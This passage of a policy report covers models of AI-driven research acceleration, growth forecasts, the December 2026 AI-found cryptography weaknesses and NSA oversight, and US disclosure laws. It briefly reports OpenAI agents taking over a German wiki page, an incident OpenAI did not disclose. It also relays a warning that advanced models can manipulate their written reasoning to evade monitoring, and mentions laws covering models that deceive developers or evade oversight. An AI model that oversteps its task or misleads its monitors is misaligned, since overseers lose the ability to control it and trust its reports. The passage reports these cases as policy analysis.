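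The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and an explosion followed in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. An explosion followed in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

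The capability estimate is probably too generous, because an AI that finishes a well-defined test task half the time is still far from able to take over that kind of work in a company. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, which Erdil and Barnett consider a likely limit and which would make an explosion less likely. But it leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which would make an explosion more likely.

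Progress is also limited because adding researchers in parallel helps only up to a point, as Epoch AI's title suggests, and because each cycle of the loop takes time. Toby Ord argues that this cycle time, which most models ignore, makes infinite growth much harder to reach than recent economic work implies. If an AI company needs three months to train and test each new model, and each model is twice as good as the last, progress can't exceed 16-fold a year unless the improvements get larger or the cycles get shorter. Progress could still be faster than exponential.

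METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself, because a one-off boost and the start of an explosion would look much the same in the first year.

#### More ideas, but smaller ones

All of these models treat ideas as interchangeable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* instead models companies that choose between small improvements and riskier combinations of distant fields. AI makes the distant combinations easier, so at first companies become more ambitious. But it also helps their rivals, and a breakthrough earns less if someone replaces it in two years instead of ten. Past a certain level of automation, companies can do better with small, safe improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations come more often, but in some of the paper's simulations its growth slows. This theory has not yet been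 tested, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that progress rises as fast as the number of discoveries.

### Where the models disagree

Optimists and pessimists agree surprisingly well about how hard ideas are to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and Jones and Tonetti use the equivalent of λ = 1 and β = 3. In the long run, growth depends on λ divided by β, which is 0.31 in one case and 0.33 in the other. Both pairs come from Bloom and colleagues. The large differences are in the other rows:

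| Parameter | Values in use | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication (λ) | 0.75 to 1 | Some evidence that it is above 0.5; possibly higher for AI than for people |
| Ideas getting harder (β) | 2.4 to 3 for the whole economy | Well-documented trend, but Fort and colleagues dispute the cause |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti; 0.61 in GATE and Tadepalli; no bottleneck in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation | About 0.4–0.5 between capital and labour in one recent estimate; for computing and researchers, estimates run from almost no substitution to easy substitution |
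| Speed of automation | People's share of tasks shrinks by 1.7% or 4% a year in Jones and Tonetti, and by about 69% a year in Tadepalli's AI research | ChatGPT's judgements of the past; METR's tests of software tasks |
| Efficiency of AI | 2.5-fold a year | Sources differ by a factor of ten |

The speed of automation probably matters most. At Jones and Tonetti's starting rates, cutting the share of tasks that people do to a tenth of its present level would take about 135 years in the slow version and 58 in the fast one, although both rates rise over time. At Tadepalli's rate for AI research, the same cut would take two years. Both sets of estimates could be roughly right, because Jones and Tonetti's describe a whole economy and Tadepalli's describes one kind of office work. In that case AI research would advance quickly while most of the economy changed slowly, and the pace of progress in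 batteries or drugs would depend on whether research in those fields is more like AI research or more like the rest of the economy.

Better measurements could narrow some of these ranges fairly soon. According to Tadepalli, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion in AI research, more than knowing everything else in the model. AI companies already have much of the data.

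### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Published forecasts still range from barely noticeable to unrecognisable. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7 points. Most of the later figures are higher:

| Source | Date | Growth | Years to double at that pace |
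|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century in a decade | 2025 | About 13% a year (technology) | 6 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | March 2026 | 2.5% in 2075 | 28 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | March 2026 | Nearly 10% in 2040 | 7 |
| Jones, fast version | May 2026 | 13% in 2040 | 6 |
| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | At least 30% by 2040 | Under 3 |

Only some of these are predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely once AI matches human researchers, and Bayesian Investor expects the 30%. Jones and Tonetti give scenarios without probabilities. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives odds, but for AI progress rather than the economy. It estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% that better chip designs alone could, and 80% that building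 more chips alone could.

The trend behind these forecasts has sped up since they were made. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that AI's time horizon doubled every seven months, and expected AI to handle many month-long thinking tasks within three to six years. METR now reports a doubling time of 131 days, which shortens the same extrapolation to about two to four years.

They also predicted that progress would speed up most in mathematics and computer science and least in fields with slow experiments, such as drug development. So far that has been right. Mathematics advanced rapidly in 2026, while the latest figures showed drugs spending longer in clinical development than the year before. But Jones and Tonetti's weak links would produce much the same pattern at this stage, so this evidence doesn't settle the argument.

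The two sides also disagree less about the distant future than about 2040. Jones argues that growth won't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but he expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse would agree, and add that most of the change could come in the last few years of that period.

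## What does low visibility mean for oversight?

If AI speeds up research, much of the change will happen inside a few companies before anyone can buy the results. Public debate is mostly about products. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice leads to news stories and lawsuits, but when only a developer's own staff can use a model, outsiders have nothing to test or complain about. Many rules also focus on products. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to the research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market, or to AI systems built and used solely for scientific research.

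For most research, it is sensible to oversee the product rather than the research itself. Nobody needs to inspect a battery company's search for an electrolyte, because safety rules will apply to the battery before anyone puts it in a car. But some results matter before they become products. A way to break a code is useful to a thief as soon as someone finds it, and a model that speeds up AI research can help build its successor without ever going on sale.

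### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately in recent months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and the companies didn't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

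The US government heard first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. In them, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The officials included some from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

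The public learned of the weaknesses on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that day the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These newer methods are designed to withstand a future quantum computer and, according to the two companies, don't share the weaknesses.

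So some officials probably knew months before the public did. Outsiders can't work out the exact delay because the companies withheld the discovery dates, their methods, and the names of the affected algorithms.

They had a good reason to withhold the details, which could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But the silence also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The price of bitcoin fell sharply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms, so it gave little help to a hospital deciding which system to replace first. The security expert Christopher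 Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can disable important systems. He argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

Some of the confusion came from AI-generated papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, which are unrelated to the private findings. The papers are about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. According to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the attack they describe would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten systems in use today. Anthropic had also published two attacks in July, because neither affected any system in use (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). Withholding only dangerous findings is a reasonable policy, but outsiders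 can't check how a company decides which findings are dangerous if they never hear of the ones it withholds.

#### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and both dated Google's to November. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, but couldn't establish whether every company complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. Several news organisations have reported one, which makes it fairly believable, but the public evidence still comes only from anonymous sources.

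Reuters' sources also described rules the NSA had proposed to the companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. It isn't clear whether the rules would be binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

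Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so they have less reason to trust it if fewer experts try. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. If they don't, a pause holds back defenders while their adversaries continue. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement.

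The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. But a pause wouldn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival could repeat the findings 90 days after the December announcement, it would have them in early March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of that year, with critical systems done earlier, and many other organisations will take longer.

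The 90 days may not apply to cryptography, and the two companies' head start is secret. Still, Goldwasser's argument looks strong against a long pause, but weaker against a short one that gives companies time to secure what they have already found.

#### Oversight that the public can't see

Officials may be watching AI work that the public doesn't see. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption findings.

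Secret oversight can work well when the overseer is competent, and VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff for this job. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it can gain from unfixed weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses the companies found. Only people with access to classified information could answer. The agency's public call to replace old cryptography doesn't settle the question, because it came after the companies reported their findings.

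### What must companies disclose about internal use?

In the US, the main disclosure duties come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must send a summary of any assessment of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries aren't made public.

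SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, which means an actual injury or death, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A mathematical discovery in a controlled test is none of these, so the incident rule probably didn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to report the cryptographic weaknesses. The quarterly summaries might have included them if the companies had assessed them as a catastrophic risk from internal use.

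New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, two similar laws, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's closely follows California's law, including on internal use, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could be especially useful for internal use, where there are no customers to notice if a company ignores its own framework. Their usefulness depends on how closely auditors look at what staff and agents do, rather than just checking that the right documents exist.

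California and New York don't require companies to report how much of their research AI does, or how much faster their models are improving. A company that automated most of its research could have little to disclose, as long as it judged the catastrophic risks to be low.

### Should companies have to track research automation?

Most of what the public knows about research automation comes from reports that companies chose to publish, such as those giving OpenAI's figures on agents and Anthropic's figures on code. These reports are surprisingly detailed, but the companies decide what goes into them and can leave out embarrassing incidents while being open about productivity. In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that evidence had just emerged of a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking over a page on a German wiki. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident.

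OpenAI believes companies should be required to track research automation publicly. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to go further by making companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory and having outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforce them.

A leading company has a commercial reason to prefer a requirement to publish. If OpenAI alone publishes its figures, competitors learn something and give nothing back. OpenAI would lose less under a rule that applied to everyone, and it already has the systems to collect the data. The proposal could still be a good one, since the public would also learn more from several companies than from one.

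Tracking would also help if governments ever wanted to slow AI development. Anthropic has called for the option of a pause that developers could verify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that arms-control inspections took decades to develop. Without regular figures on research automation, officials would have trouble noticing that research had sped up, though the figures wouldn't prove that a company had stopped.

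The reports would have to be frequent. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can handle has recently been growing almost sevenfold a year, so an annual report could be far out of date by the time officials read it. At that pace, the length grows about 1.6-fold in three months, which makes California's quarterly schedule more useful.

A reporting duty also depends on the company knowing what its agents are doing. One of the main ways to check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning. So a company might report honestly and still miss something important.

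### The case against wider duties

The most obvious objection is that a detailed account of which research tasks agents do well would reveal trade secrets and help competitors copy the method. Anthropic kept evidence out of METR's published assessment for this reason, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid much of the problem, but the public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, as it now has to trust the NSA's.

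Disclosure itself can also be dangerous. A report that named a weak algorithm would show attackers where to look, even if it left out the method, and knowing that a weakness exists makes a long search more worthwhile. A central collection of confidential reports would be an attractive target for spies. These are good reasons to delay or restrict disclosure of specific discoveries, but they apply much less to a figure such as the share of research tasks that agents complete.

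The burden of oversight depends on who has to comply. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about seven and a half months of one person's work, plus the time of the employees it interviewed. Anthropic can easily afford that every year, but a university laboratory or a start-up with ten employees might not be able to. Exempting small organisations would solve this problem but leave a gap in oversight, since a small company can make a major discovery with someone else's model, as PSI did with its quantum computing proof.

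The hardest problem is deciding what to measure. In August, OpenAI had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for 76% of the total working time (3.1 divided by 4.1). At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work that month. Someone comparing the two percentages might conclude that OpenAI had automated about three times as much, but most of the difference could come from the different definitions.

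Official use could make the numbers less accurate. Suppose a law required an outside review once AI led half of a company's research. A company at 55% could have employees formally approve a few more of the agents' decisions, reclassify that work as led by people, and report 45% without changing the research itself. Regulators could limit this by requiring several measures, fixing the definitions in advance, and letting auditors inspect a sample of the underlying tasks. This would cost more, but a single unaudited number might be worse than none if officials relied on it.

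### Who else can use the strongest systems?

Outsiders can check companies' claims more easily if they can use the same models, but they need the developer's permission to use unreleased ones. PSI and METR both had it, while most university researchers have to use public models and pay for them. At October's median of $2,400 a day, one OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 of AI in a 250-day working year, more than many academic laboratories could spend on it. Two US public programmes can help people do science with AI, but neither gives independent researchers a right to test a model that a company is using only internally. The Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to combine AI models with the supercomputers and scientific data of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the department has signed agreements with developers including OpenAI,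 Anthropic and Google. The National AI Research Resource, led by the National Science Foundation, gives computing time and other resources to researchers and teachers outside the big companies.
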